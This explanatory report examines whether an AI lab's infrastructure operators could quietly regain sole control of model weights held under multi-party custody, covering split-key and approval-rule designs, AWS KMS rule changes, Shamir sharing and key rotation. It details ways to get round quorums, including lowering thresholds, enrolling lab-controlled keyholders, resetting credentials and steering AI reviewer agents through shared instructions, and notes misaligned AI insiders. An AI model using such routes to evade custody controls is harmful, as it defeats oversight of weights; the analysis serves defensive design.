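# Can those who run an AI lab's infrastructure quietly take back shared control of its model weights?

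## What is shared custody of model weights, and who runs the machines behind it?

Shared custody of model weights means that several people or organizations must agree before anyone can decrypt an AI model and run it. Each party whose agreement counts is a keyholder, and the minimum number who must agree is the quorum. The aim is to prevent anyone, including the company that trained the model, from using or copying it alone.

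That company usually operates the computers that enforce the arrangement. Its engineers replace old keys, enrol new keyholders, update firmware and restore backups. These tasks are necessary, but any of them can change who can decrypt the weights. The open question is whether engineers could use them to give the company sole control again (re-centralization) without the other keyholders finding out.

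Weights are the numbers that training produces. In *Security*, a conference talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) described them as massive matrices that labs keep mostly in data centres, though some researchers still had copies on their laptops. Anyone who copies the weights and has the necessary software and enough suitable chips can run the model at full strength, and the lab cannot recall the copy or switch it off. Thiergart added that a thief can remove the safety training the lab did before release.

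### One decryption from start to finish

Encryption lets a lab protect a very large file by guarding a small key. Engineers normally encrypt large files in two layers, which is called envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. The lab can store the encrypted data key beside the weights because it is useless without the wrapping key. The wrapping key sits in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without releasing them. A key-management service, which is software in front of the HSM, controls who may request which operations.

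*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format that works this way. Each matrix in the model gets its own data key, and one master key wraps all the data keys. In a test on Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters and 707 matrices, the wrapped keys and other added metadata took up about 178 kilobytes, compared with more than 60 gigabytes for the weights. An administrator can therefore move the model to a different wrapping key by rewriting a few hundred kilobytes at most, without changing the encrypted weights.

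Suppose a lab wants to start its model on a new group of accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models. With a quorum in place, the sequence is roughly this:

1. An engineer copies the encrypted weight file to the new machines. The file is still unreadable.
2. A loading program reads the file's header, finds the wrapped data key, and checks a digital signature to confirm that nobody has altered the header.
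3. The program sends the wrapped data key to the key-management service with an attestation, a statement signed by the machine's hardware that reports which device and code are running.
4. The service checks the request against its rules: whether the machine and the code are on the approved list, and whether enough keyholders have agreed.
5. The HSM uses the wrapping key to decrypt the data key, and the service returns the data key over an encrypted connection.
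6. The program decrypts the weights and loads them into the accelerators, and the model runs.

Zhu and colleagues' design differs in that its key service sends the master key itself to the loading program, whereas an HSM would keep the key inside. A program that has received the master key could then decrypt anything else protected by that key without another request to the service. They also assume that the key service is trustworthy and leave its protection outside the scope of their paper. That is reasonable for a paper about a file format, but it means they don't consider the people who administer the service.

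The keyholders approve opening the weights on certain machines, but they do not approve each use afterwards. How much the people running those machines can then read depends on the hardware. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defending AI labs against the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want accelerators to decrypt weights only inside the chip, where the host computer cannot reach them. They report that current products fall short because memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a protected area of the host's main processor, and because commercial vendors leave physical attacks out of their threat models. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked industry, government and civil society leaders what AI security most needs. Hardware protection of weights during use ranked fourth in importance and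 a purpose-built secure weight module eighth, and both still have to be built.

Training leaves the weights unencrypted on the lab's own machines. A quorum controls them only after the lab encrypts them and deletes every other copy, since even one unencrypted copy on a laptop would let someone bypass the quorum. An outside keyholder has no simple way to confirm that the lab has done this.

### A split key and an approval rule

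People use phrases such as "three of five" and "multi-party control" for two quite different designs.

In a split-key design, software divides the wrapping key into five shares so that any three are enough to use the key and any two reveal nothing about it. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) shows the effect of splitting a key outside AI, where several sites pool encrypted data for a joint analysis. In the ordinary version, a coordinator holds the whole secret key and could in principle decrypt each site's contribution before adding them up. In the split version, three sites generate the key together, each keeps only its own share, and no group smaller than all three can decrypt. The results matched an unencrypted calculation to within 1.73 × 10⁻¹² in every coefficient, so the sites lost almost no accuracy. However, because decryption needs every share, losing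 one would leave nobody able to decrypt. A three-of-five quorum still works after two shares are lost.

In an approval-rule design, the HSM holds the whole wrapping key instead of splitting it among the keyholders. The five keyholders have credentials for approving requests, and the service counts the approvals. The HSM is able to use the key at any moment, and the only restriction is a configuration that sets the threshold at three and lists who can approve. Such a rule can be as small as the access policy in CryptoTensors, which is a short, digitally signed text in the file's header. Whoever has the signing key could sign a header with a different text.

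The difference matters when two keyholders also control the machines. If the key is split so that three shares are needed, they can't produce the missing share by changing a setting. If the system instead requires three approvals, they need either a third approval or a lower number in the configuration. Makers of HSMs and key services can require separate approvals for configuration changes, but this moves the problem to whoever grants those approvals. An outsider may find the two designs hard to tell apart, because the smartcards five people bring to a formal ceremony could hold either key shares or login credentials.

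If three keyholders send their shares of the wrapping key to one machine, that machine has the entire key during the operation, and a dishonest operator could keep it. The keyholders can avoid this by each doing part of the decryption with their own share, as the sites in the statistical example do, so that the whole wrapping key never exists in one place. But the decryption still produces the data key on a machine that the lab's administrators run, so splitting the wrapping key protects the weights during a decryption much less than it protects the wrapping key between decryptions.

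### Five keyholders, quorum three

The example from here on is a hypothetical lab with five keyholders guarding its weights and a quorum of three. Two keyholders are employees of the lab and the other three are outsiders who do not answer to it, so the lab needs at least one outsider to reach a quorum.

Five people can form ten groups of three, and each group includes at least one outsider. This guarantees only that the lab can't reach the quorum alone. It needs to persuade just one of the three outsiders, so they can block it only if all three refuse. The three outsiders could reach the quorum without the lab, but they would have neither the encrypted file nor the accelerators to run the model. Because the lab is only one person short, a single change would let it reach the quorum alone, such as lowering the quorum to two or putting an employee in an outsider's seat.

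Votes are only part of the picture, because some of the most powerful parties may not be keyholders at all.

| Party | What it can do | Whom it answers to in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Keyholders | Approve or refuse a decryption | Two answer to the lab, three do not |
| Administrators | Change the settings, code or hardware of the custody system | The lab's leadership |
| Leadership | Hire, instruct and dismiss the administrators and the two employee keyholders | The lab's board |
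| Cloud or data-centre host | Reach the machines physically, and in some cases run the key-management service | Its contract with the lab |

A keyholder typically sees a request on a screen and has to trust that the machines, which administrators control, will do what it describes. An administrator may be a program or a person. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned or compromised AI models as a distinct kind of insider threat, but leave specific measures against them to later drafts. The host may not act independently of the lab, even if it looks like an independent party. A cloud company's staff take instructions from the customer's account, which the lab's administrators control. If the lab owns its data centre, the lab is the host.

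Even if leadership has no password or key share, it has authority over the people who do, so the two employee votes and the administrators' powers are best counted as belonging to one party.

Companies ordinarily design security to protect their property from thieves, and they assume the chief executive is on the owner's side. The case for treating leaders as a threat comes from research on how people who control AI could abuse it, especially Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Forethought, a research organization, argues that the people most likely to stage a coup with advanced AI are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. One route is for an executive to demand sole use of the strongest system on grounds of security or productivity, then use it for strategy, cyber attacks or weapons design. Forethought concludes that a lab's security must hold against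 even its most senior insiders, and suggests that access to models without guardrails could require several people's permission.

The argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, which Forethought described in April 2025 as far beyond the systems that existed then. But it also gives a reason not to wait for such AI before acting. Today, a leader who wants a custody setting changed has to find an engineer to change it, and the engineer may refuse or tell someone. Forethought expects labs to replace much of their staff with AI systems, possibly ones that follow any instruction that isn't clearly illegal. A lab with such systems as administrators would lose the informal check that its engineers provide now.

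Forethought also concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends. But it replies that some safeguards, such as the terms of a contract with a government, are beyond any one party's power to remove, and that many people would seize power only if the chance fell into their hands. An approval rule that the lab's own administrators can edit is easy for one party to remove, whereas a split key with three shares outside the lab is harder. Even an imperfect quorum is useful against people who would seize power only if it were easy, provided that getting round it takes deliberate effort and carries some risk of discovery.

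### The draft standard and published practice

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft, version 0.1 of March 2026, for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants frontier labs to be able to reach its highest security level by 2028 or 2029. They thank senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI among the contributors, but note that this does not imply endorsement. The draft supplements a US government catalogue of security controls and adopts its dual authorization rule, which requires two authorized people to approve certain actions. The draft applies the rule especially to operations on "covered models", the ones that need the highest protection, and on the cryptographic keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian from the most heavily vetted of five staff levels. Labs may enforce the rule through "cryptographic split-knowledge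 mechanisms or multi-party authorization workflows", so either design would satisfy it.

The lab keeps most of the discretion. It designates which models are covered, decides which actions need two people, and sets the vetting level for each post. The rule does not require either person to come from outside the lab. The draft has labs build their secure areas to parts of the standard that US intelligence agencies use for rooms holding secret material, but the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits those areas. This power covers the facilities, and the draft does not extend it to the list of keyholders or the quorum. The draft lists as an open question whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

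They were mainly concerned about foreign intelligence services, and a second signature is a sensible defence against a bribed or planted employee. It does much less against the lab's own leadership, because the two signatories and the officer who certified the building can all work for the same chief executive.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described its own practice in similar terms. Its *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called for two-party control over every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. No one would have standing access to critical systems. An employee who needed access would ask a coworker for it, for a limited time and with a business reason, so both parties would be inside the company. In May 2025, when Anthropic activated a stricter tier of safeguards, it listed two-party authorization for access to model weights among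 more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. An online critique, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy that promised robust controls on basic insider risk but put sophisticated insiders out of scope. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026.

Version 3.2 of the policy, in effect since April 2026, does give some powers to people outside Anthropic's management. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint board members, may request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The trustees, the board and all full-time employees also receive the unredacted *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. Trustees who object to a decryption can protest, but these powers don't let them block it. The three outsiders in the example can block it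 if they all withhold their key shares and the quorum stays at three.

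## Who approves a change to the approval rules?

The three outsiders in the example can refuse every decryption and still lose their veto if somebody changes the list of keyholders or the quorum. The lab is one approval short, so any one of these changes gives it sole control:

- The lab enrols a sixth keyholder whom it controls. It then has three votes out of six, and the quorum is still three.
- The lab replaces one outsider with an employee, which gives it three votes out of five.
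- The lab lowers the quorum to two.

In an approval-rule design, each change requires editing a line or two of the custody configuration, which sets the keyholders, the quorum, the approval rules, the enrolled machines and the approved code. In a split-key design, the lab would also need new key shares, which it can't make from the two its employees hold.

Suppose decryption requires approval from three of five keyholders, two of whom are lab employees, but any two of the lab's administrators can edit the configuration. The administrators can lower the quorum to two, let the two employees approve a decryption, and set the quorum back to three. An outside keyholder who checks the settings a day later will find nothing wrong unless somebody kept a record of earlier settings that the administrators can't alter. Before relying on her vote, she needs to know who may change the configuration as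 well as who may decrypt.

A designer can make the rule for changing rules apply to itself. If every rule change requires four signatures, then so does changing that number. Without this, the rule could itself be open to change, and it would seem to need another rule to protect it, then another to protect that one.

### How AWS KMS changes its own rules

The best documented system of this kind is the Key Management Service of Amazon Web Services (AWS KMS), which keeps encryption keys for Amazon's cloud customers in a large fleet of HSMs. Quorums govern changes to the fleet, but customers' everyday decryption requests don't need one. AWS KMS is therefore useful for studying how rules are changed, but much less so for studying shared decryption.

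AWS groups its HSMs into domains. According to AWS's *Domains and domain state*, the state of a domain has these parts besides its name:

- the members, which are the HSMs in the domain, with their public keys;
- the operators, who are the administrators allowed to sign commands, with their public keys and roles;
- the rules, which set the quorum for each command;
- the domain keys, which all the member HSMs share and which encrypt the customers' keys.

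According to AWS's *Internal communication security*, operators change the domain state through quorum-signed commands. One operator writes and signs a command, and another adds a signature. The HSM checks the signatures using the signers' public keys, which are stored in the domain state. It then checks that the signers satisfy the rule for that command. A rule specifies roles and a minimum number of signers, such as two people from one role. A domain could therefore require two signatures for a routine key rotation and five to add an operator.

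An update then takes four steps:

1. A quorum of operators sends an HSM a signed command to modify the domain.
2. The HSM produces the new state and exports it as a signed token, but its own state stays as it was.
3. A second command tells each HSM named in the token to adopt the new state.
4. Those HSMs check the command and the token, unpack the domain keys, and update themselves.

An ordinary server in the domain carries the token between the HSMs, which never communicate directly. The server can't alter the token unnoticed, because the HSMs check the signature on it.

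If a lab built its custody system this way, with the five keyholders as operators, enrolling a sixth keyholder or replacing an outsider would take the command to modify operators, and lowering the quorum would take the command to modify rules. AWS also has a command to modify members, which offers another way to take control. The exported token contains the domain keys, encrypted separately for every HSM on the members list. Anyone who got a fake HSM onto that list and held its private key could then decrypt the domain keys without asking the keyholders. The outsiders would therefore want a say over the list of HSMs as well as the list of keyholders.

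Each new state must be approved under the rules of the one before it. When an HSM joins a domain or updates its state, it authenticates the command using its existing domain's rules. Under Amazon's patent *Web of trust management in a distributed system*, new quorum rules take effect only if the signatures on them satisfy the old quorum rules. A machine that has been offline for several versions can check version 6 against version 5, then 7 against 6, until it reaches the current one. The patent matches the service's documentation on this point, though it is weaker evidence because a patent describes what its owner might build.

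Without this check, an administrator could write a configuration with a quorum of one and approve it under its own rule. But the check doesn't help much if the lab persuades one outsider once. Suppose an outsider resigns, and one of the remaining two joins the employees in signing a change that gives the empty seat to a third employee. The signatures satisfy the existing rule, and the lab now has the three votes it needs to approve every later change alone, including the removal of the outsider who signed. Approving a decryption opens the weights on particular machines, while approving this change permanently gives up the outsiders' veto. That is a reason to make membership changes harder to approve than decryptions.

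### What the 2019 proof covers

*A Machine-Checked Proof of Security for AWS Key Management Service* (Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues, 2019) proves that this method of managing a domain keeps the domain keys secret. Three of the paper's ten authors worked at AWS. The proof is written in EasyCrypt, a program that checks every step of a cryptographic argument. It is 15,000 lines long, and 500 of those lines describe the protocol.

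Their attacker is a malicious insider who can add and remove HSMs and servers, and can insert, delete or change the messages between them. He also has the signing keys of dishonest operators. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the worst he can do is make the system stop responding.

The theorem caps his chance of doing better at

2 × [(O + H) × s + K × e + r]

where O, H and K are the largest numbers of operators, HSMs and domain keys, s is the chance of forging a signature, e is the chance of breaking the encryption, and r adds up three more small terms of the same kind. With modern cryptography all of these chances are negligible, and the total remains so for any realistic number of people and machines.

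The formula does not include the chance that the operators themselves collude. Almeida and colleagues instead assume that if a change takes n operators, any n genuine operators include at least one who is honest. A genuine operator is a real one, not an identity the attacker has made up. An honest operator is a genuine one who also follows the protocol and signs only true statements about which machines and people are genuine.

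At the start, every HSM, server and operator on the list is genuine. An HSM accepts a new list only if at least n operators on the old list have vouched for every newcomer. By assumption, at least one of those n is honest and wouldn't vouch for a fake, so every newcomer is genuine. The same assumption applies to the new list, so the same reasoning covers every later update.

Almeida and colleagues assume that an honest operator can tell whether another operator is genuine, but not whether he is honest. This is a problem for a custody system. An outsider could follow the protocol perfectly and still vouch for a new keyholder who works for the lab, because that person is exactly who he claims to be. The proof rules out impostors, but the balance between lab and outsiders is only assumed.

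The proof does not cover lowering the quorum. In the model, an HSM rejects any update that changes n, but the real service has a command for changing the quorum rules.

The first list is also taken on trust. An HSM will sign a first list with any members and any rules, and Almeida and colleagues say that nothing can be guaranteed unless that list is honest. An administrator who sets up a second domain with laxer rules doesn't get the original domain's keys, because the encryption ties them to that domain's list. But if the lab creates the original domain alone, the outsiders have to trust the lab's account of what was on the first list.

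Finally, the proof covers a mathematical model of the protocol, not the software that carries it out. AWS used good engineering practices to check that software, which had about 16,500 lines of Java at the time. It tested the code against the model, and it ran an automatic check whenever the code changed to confirm that no domain key could leave through the interface unencrypted.

### Approvers with the same employer

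Assuming that any n operators include an honest one means assuming that the list never contains n dishonest operators. With a quorum of three, the domain can tolerate two dishonest operators.

In the example, the lab's two employees count as dishonest because they would follow an order from its leadership. The assumption therefore holds only while all three outsiders are honest. If the lab gets a third employee onto the list, the assumption fails, even if every signature approving the change was valid. Making the list longer doesn't raise the number of dishonest operators it can tolerate, which depends on the quorum and stays at two.

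If all the operators work for the same company, the assumption still holds against bribed or disgruntled employees, since three of them are unlikely to be on the same list and find each other. AWS is addressing this threat when it promises that "no single operator can modify the critical security protections". But an order from management can make every operator ready to sign within an afternoon, even if none was before.

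In an invented example, three approvers each have a 0.5 chance of complying with an improper request. If they decide independently, the chance that all three comply is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. If all three follow one superior, who has a 0.5 chance of saying yes, the chance is 0.5. With ten approvers, the chance is about 0.001 if they decide independently and still 0.5 if they follow the superior.

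Having outsiders decide independently helps protect shared control only when the lab needs several of them to agree. In the example, the lab needs just one of three, so it can ask them in turn and stop when one agrees. If each has a 0.5 chance of complying and they decide independently, the chance that at least one complies is 0.875. The outsiders would be a stronger check if they all followed one sensible person.

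Thiergart and colleagues build on NIST's catalogue of security controls, which suggests reducing collusion by rotating the people who give dual authorization. Rotation makes it harder for two employees to collude for long, but it doesn't protect against a superior to whom everyone in the rotation reports.

Approvers can work for different organizations and still be under one party's control. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) compares versions of a two-of-three approval rule that differ in how people recover lost credentials. When the approvers share one recovery process, whoever runs it can produce enough approvals alone, even though the rule still requires two of three. If the lab's help desk can reset the outsiders' logins, it can approve in their names without changing the keyholder list or the quorum. The paper also analyzes a hardware security module (HSM) that accepts whatever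 credentials and approvals a client computer supplies. Whoever controls that computer can get a request accepted, even though the key stays inside the HSM.

The outsiders may also all depend on the same source of information. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) count how many faults it takes to mislead enough approvers. In their three-of-five example, three reviewers rely on the same out-of-date data source, so one fault is enough. They also prove that adding reviewers without raising the threshold never increases the number of faults required. The work is theory with simulations of programmed faults, but it fits the outsiders' position well. If all three read about a proposed change on a screen that the lab's administrators run, one false description misleads them all. Each would need to compare the old and new configurations on her own equipment and sign the exact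 text of the new one.

### AI agents as approvers

Some approvers may be programs. Amazon's patent already let an "operator" be a computer acting on input from a person or an automated process, and Forethought expects labs to hand much of their staff's work to AI systems. A lab could have several AI agents review each configuration change and count their approvals towards the quorum.

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes how approval by several reviewers could fail without any attack on the voting. In its example, a proposal would let a software account change a live system it could previously only read. Several AI reviewers get the same request and evidence. Each logs in properly, signs the right message and votes on time, and they approve a change that breaks the separation they were supposed to protect. The paper gives shared models, training data, prompts and sources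 as reasons why such reviewers might all make the same mistake.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how often this happens on ordinary tasks. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models, which approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The correct answer was known for every item. They then estimated how far the models' errors were correlated, on a scale from 0 (the errors are unrelated) to 1 (the models fail together).

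Repeated votes by the same model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and taking a majority of three such votes was hardly better than taking one. Votes by openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. With that correlation and the 0.5 chance from the illustration above, Li and Hai's basic formula gives about a 28 percent chance that all three approvers say yes, compared with 12.5 percent for independent approvers and 50 percent for approvers who always agree. Requiring unanimity among different models still helps, but much less than a calculation that assumes independence would suggest.

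Buying the models from different companies may not solve this. After adjusting for the models' ability and the type of task, Li and Hai found no clear sign that models from the same family shared more errors on bad items than models from different families did. They recommend measuring how particular models fail together instead of assuming that models from different families make different mistakes.

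The study's tasks were standard benchmarks, and nobody was trying to deceive the models. A request written to get past AI reviewers might succeed more often than these figures suggest, since wording that fools one model may fool the others. The study also measured mistakes, not obedience. If the lab writes the instructions for every reviewing agent, a single edit to those instructions can change all their votes, even if the agents run on different models. Agents that the lab runs should therefore be grouped with its employees when counting votes.

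### What stronger rules for changes would cost

The most direct remedy is to require outsiders' signatures on every change to the configuration. AWS's rule format could express this, since each rule specifies the signers' roles as well as their number. A lab could create a role for outsiders and require signatures from two people in that role for any command that changes keyholders, machines or rules. The requirement must also cover the command that assigns roles. Otherwise, an administrator could give an employee the outsider role and use that employee's signature.

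Routine work would need a lighter rule. AWS rotates its domain keys every day, and it would be impractical to call on two outsiders each time. Replacing a failed HSM, however, does change the list of machines, and it has to be done at short notice. So the outsiders, or technical staff working for them, would have to be reachable at all hours and able to tell a real HSM from a fake one. They would probably want to be paid, and if the lab paid them they would be less independent.

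Outsiders' signatures also have to reach a machine that checks them properly. Porechna (2026), in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures*, points out that in HSM-based custody of digital assets, ordinary trusted code counts the approvals, and an attacker who steals enough approvers' signing keys can get past it. Her design requires each approver to provide both a signature and a contribution made from a secret share. Together, the shares produce a one-time code tied to that request. Nobody with fewer shares than the quorum can work out the code, so stealing only the signing keys is not enough. This design takes more upkeep, since each set of shares works once and the approvers have to create new sets together in advance. The machine that checks the code also still has to run the right software.

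Requiring a higher quorum for changes than for decryptions is simpler. The next table again uses invented numbers and assumes that the lab's two employees always sign. The middle columns show the chance that the lab gets an improper change through if each outsider decides independently. The last column shows the chance that a legitimate change fails because too few outsiders can be reached.

| Signatures needed for a change | Outsiders who must sign | Change passes if each outsider has a 0.5 chance of agreeing | Change passes if each has a 0.1 chance of agreeing | Legitimate change fails if each has a 0.1 chance of being unreachable |
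|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | One | 0.875 | 0.271 | 0.001 |
| Four of five | Two | 0.500 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Five of five | Three | 0.125 | 0.001 | 0.271 |

Raising the quorum from three to four makes a large difference when the outsiders are hard to persuade, and the drawbacks are moderate. With a quorum of five, a single lost key or stubborn outsider freezes the configuration permanently. Decryption could continue, because it still takes only three. But the lab couldn't replace keyholders or machines, and its engineers would have good reason to want an emergency override, which would be another way to change the rules. If all three outsiders follow one person, none of these quorums gives more protection than that person's judgment.

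A waiting period gives outsiders time to object to a change they didn't sign, or one they signed after being given a false description of it. In AWS's update procedure, the wait would fit naturally between the export of the new state in step 2 and the command to adopt it in step 3. The delay is useful only if outsiders hear about the pending change and can cancel it, and if the administrators can't shorten the wait or adjust the clock. How long it should last depends on how quickly somebody would notice a bad change.

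The main drawback is slowness in an emergency. Thiergart and colleagues repeat NIST's advice to weigh the risk of dual authorization where safety demands an immediate response, and a compulsory wait increases that risk. If a thief steals an outsider's signing key, for instance, the other keyholders will want to cancel it at once. An exception for urgent removals would let them, but the lab could also use it to remove the outsiders one after another. Once all three were gone, the two remaining keyholders could not meet the quorum of three, and the lab could argue that it had to lower the quorum to recover its own model. Suspending a keyholder for a few days, while still counting the seat as an outsider's, would stop the thief from using the key without changing the balance between the lab and the outsiders.

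The last remedy is to keep the wrapping key in an external key manager, a system outside the lab that other people run. AWS offers a similar arrangement, called an external key store. When AWS KMS needs to encrypt or decrypt a data key, it sends the request to a proxy that the customer runs, and the proxy passes it to an HSM outside AWS's data centres. AWS states that only the external key manager can then make the data readable, and that its owner can cut off access by disconnecting it.

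If an outside body ran such a system for the lab's weights, the external manager would still block decryption even if the lab's administrators rewrote every rule on their own machines. But AWS designed external key stores for customers who don't want AWS to have their keys. If a lab rents cloud servers and runs the external manager itself, it protects its weights from AWS but gives the other keyholders no added protection.

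AWS says in *External key stores* that for most workloads, the extra work and the risks to availability and performance outweigh the perceived security benefits. AWS's comparison of its key stores lists a 99.999 percent availability commitment for the standard one, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year, and no such commitment for the external one. It also rates all the options as equally secure. That is fair if the customer trusts AWS's operators, but an external key store is meant for customers who don't want to rely on that trust.

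These drawbacks should matter less for model weights than for an online shop's database. The lab needs the wrapping key when it loads the model onto machines, and machines already running the model can keep running through an outage. The lab would notice the outage when it tried to restart a crashed cluster or add capacity. Permanent loss of the key is more serious. AWS's *Demystifying KMS keys operations, bring your own key (BYOK), custom key store* warns that when customers run their own HSMs, a hardware failure or a lost key can make the data unrecoverable. The outside body would therefore need a dependable backup.

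The equipment is cheap by a frontier lab's standards. For a different option, in which customers control dedicated HSMs inside AWS, an older AWS post gives a minimum of two HSMs at $1,000 or more a month each, or about $24,000 a year in total. Staff who can answer requests day and night would cost far more.

Some cheaper arrangements give up part of the protection. AWS suggests that a company and an outside partner can share a key through the partner's account, with both accounts logging each use. An outside body could similarly hold the lab's wrapping key in its own AWS account. The lab's administrators couldn't edit the access policy, and the standard availability commitment would apply, but the outsiders would be trusting Amazon's operators instead of the lab's. AWS also mentions importing a key into the service with a very short expiry time to get similar control without the availability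 risk. An outsider could import the wrapping key only when a decryption was due. If the account belonged to the lab, though, the lab's administrators would decide who could use the key until it expired.

An external key manager has its own administrators and configuration. If two of the outside body's staff can change its rules, a lab that wants to regain control needs only the cooperation of those two people, or of their superior, so the outside body should have its own quorum for changes. Like the three outsiders, the outside body couldn't run the model by itself, but it could refuse to decrypt, so a lab that agrees to this arrangement lets the outside body stop it from restarting its own model.

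## What happens to the old shares when a key is rotated or a keyholder replaced?

When an outside keyholder is replaced in an approval-rule design, an administrator removes one login and adds another after the other keyholders approve the successor. In a split-key design, the keyholder who resigned still has a share of the key, which is a number that could help decrypt the weights before the resignation. No administrator can disable that share. Whether it can still help decrypt the weights depends on how the shares fit together, which keys the lab replaces, and who deletes what.

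### How Shamir sharing splits a key

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them, but no fewer, can open. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir's method instead gives each scientist a single number.

Just as two points fix a straight line, three points fix a curve of the form y = a + bx + cx². The dealer, meaning the person or program that splits the key, sets a equal to the key, picks b and c at random, and gives each keyholder a different point on the curve. Any three keyholders can combine their points to work out the curve and find the key.

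Real systems use enormous numbers, but this example can be followed by hand because it uses arithmetic modulo 31, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 31. Suppose the wrapping key is 7 and the dealer picks f(x) = 7 + 5x + 3x². Keyholder 1 gets f(1), which is 15, and keyholder 2 gets f(2), which is 29. For keyholder 3 the sum is 49, which leaves a remainder of 18. Keyholders 4 and 5 get 13 and 14. The first three keyholders are outsiders, and the last two are the lab's employees.

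Keyholders 1 to 3 recover the key with the formula 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3). That gives 45 − 87 + 18 = −24, which is 7 modulo 31. Other groups of three use the same method with different multipliers.

If only keyholders 1 and 2 pool their shares, they can work out that the key is f(3) − 42, but they don't know f(3), the missing share. It could be any of 31 numbers, each of which gives a different key. All 31 keys are equally likely, so the two keyholders know no more about the key than someone with no shares.

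### Four operations that people call rotation

An engineer who says the lab has "rotated its keys" could mean any of four things, which differ in what someone could do with three old shares that nobody deleted.

| Operation | What is new | What three old shares can still open |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating the wrapping key | The wrapping key, its shares and the wrapped data key | Any surviving copy of the old wrapped data key, and with it the current weights |
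| Re-encrypting the weights | The data key and the encrypted weight file | Old copies of the file; the new file too, if the wrapping key stayed the same |
| Refreshing shares | The shares, for the same keyholders | Everything the wrapping key protects |
| Resharing | The shares, for different keyholders or a different quorum | Everything the wrapping key protects |

Rotating the wrapping key does not change the data key, so anyone who kept the old wrapped copy can unwrap it with three old shares and decrypt the file the lab uses today.

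To re-encrypt the weights, a machine decrypts the whole file and encrypts it again with a new data key. If the lab replaces the wrapping key at the same time, old shares can't open the new file, but they can still open any copy of the old file, which contains the same model. Re-encryption therefore protects later versions of the model much better than the version already in circulation. It also puts the unencrypted weights on a machine the lab runs, so the outsiders should treat it as seriously as any other decryption.

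Refreshing and resharing do not change the wrapping key. The lab should use them when a keyholder leaves or may have lost a share. If somebody may already have the wrapping key, neither helps, and the lab has to replace both that key and the key it encrypts.

### Why old shares still work together

To refresh the shares, the keyholders add a second curve that is zero at x = 0. If that curve is 4x + 2x², each keyholder adds its value at her own x to her old share, again modulo 31.

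| Keyholder | Old share | Update | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (outsider) | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| 2 (outsider) | 29 | 16 | 14 |
| 3 (outsider) | 18 | 30 | 17 |
| 4 (lab employee) | 13 | 17 | 30 |
| 5 (lab employee) | 14 | 8 | 22 |

The new shares lie on 7 + 9x + 5x². The same formula gives 63 − 42 + 17 = 38, which is again 7 modulo 31. Combining old share 1 with new shares 2 and 3 gives 45 − 42 + 17 = 20 instead, so the mixture fails. Shamir recommended changing the curve often because a thief then has to collect enough shares from the same "edition" of it.

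But the old numbers, 15, 29 and 18, still lie on the old curve, and that curve still gives 7, which is still the key.

*Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) turned the idea into a full protocol for keys that have to last for years. If a key lives for five years and the holders refresh their shares weekly, an attacker has one week, rather than five years, to break into enough places. The holders create each update together. Every holder makes up a curve, sends the others their points on it, and adds all the points she receives to her own share. If even one honest holder picks her curve at random and keeps it private, nobody else knows the total. Anyone who did know the whole update could convert old shares into new ones. For example, a lab that chose the update alone would know that keyholder 1 had added 6, so it could convert an old share of 15 into the new share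 of 21.

Refreshing is a strong defence against a thief who breaks in slowly, but it does very little against the lab in the example. The two employees get shares in every edition and can keep them all, so the lab needs only one outsider's share from any edition to complete a set. With a quorum of four, the lab would need two outsiders' shares from the same edition, so a leaked share from the March edition would be useless with one from the June edition.

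However, Herzberg and colleagues' proof doesn't cover that quorum. It assumes that fewer than half of the holders are corrupt in any period, and that the honest ones can reach the quorum by themselves. Five holders with a quorum of four should be able to keep the key secret even if three of them, a majority, are corrupt. *Communication-Efficient Proactive Secret Sharing for Dynamic Groups with Dishonest Majorities* (Eldefrawy, Lepoint and Leroux, 2019) describes a protocol for groups in which a majority may be corrupt.

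### Nobody can prove from a distance that she deleted a share

Shamir noted that deleting a share requires the person leaving to make it inaccessible "even to himself". The others can't do this for her.

The others can't check that a keyholder has deleted her old share. She can prove that she has a share by using it, but no test shows that she hasn't kept a copy. Even if she sends a signed statement, a log from her computer or a video of a disk being shredded, she could have copied the share onto paper beforehand. A hardware security module (HSM) that creates the share internally and never releases it offers better evidence, because it can sign a statement that it has erased the share. The others then have to trust the manufacturer, the firmware, and anyone who could have made a backup.

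*Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications* (Desmedt and Jajodia, 1997) gives a rule for how many old holders must erase their shares when a key moves to new holders. If any t of l old holders could use the key, then l − t + 1 of them must erase their shares and the temporary pieces they made during the transfer. For a three-of-five key, three holders must do this, which leaves two old shares, one too few to use the key.

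In the example, the outsiders have to assume that the employees will keep their old shares, so all three outsiders must erase theirs. If one of them forgets a copy on an old laptop and the lab gets hold of it, the lab has three compatible shares.

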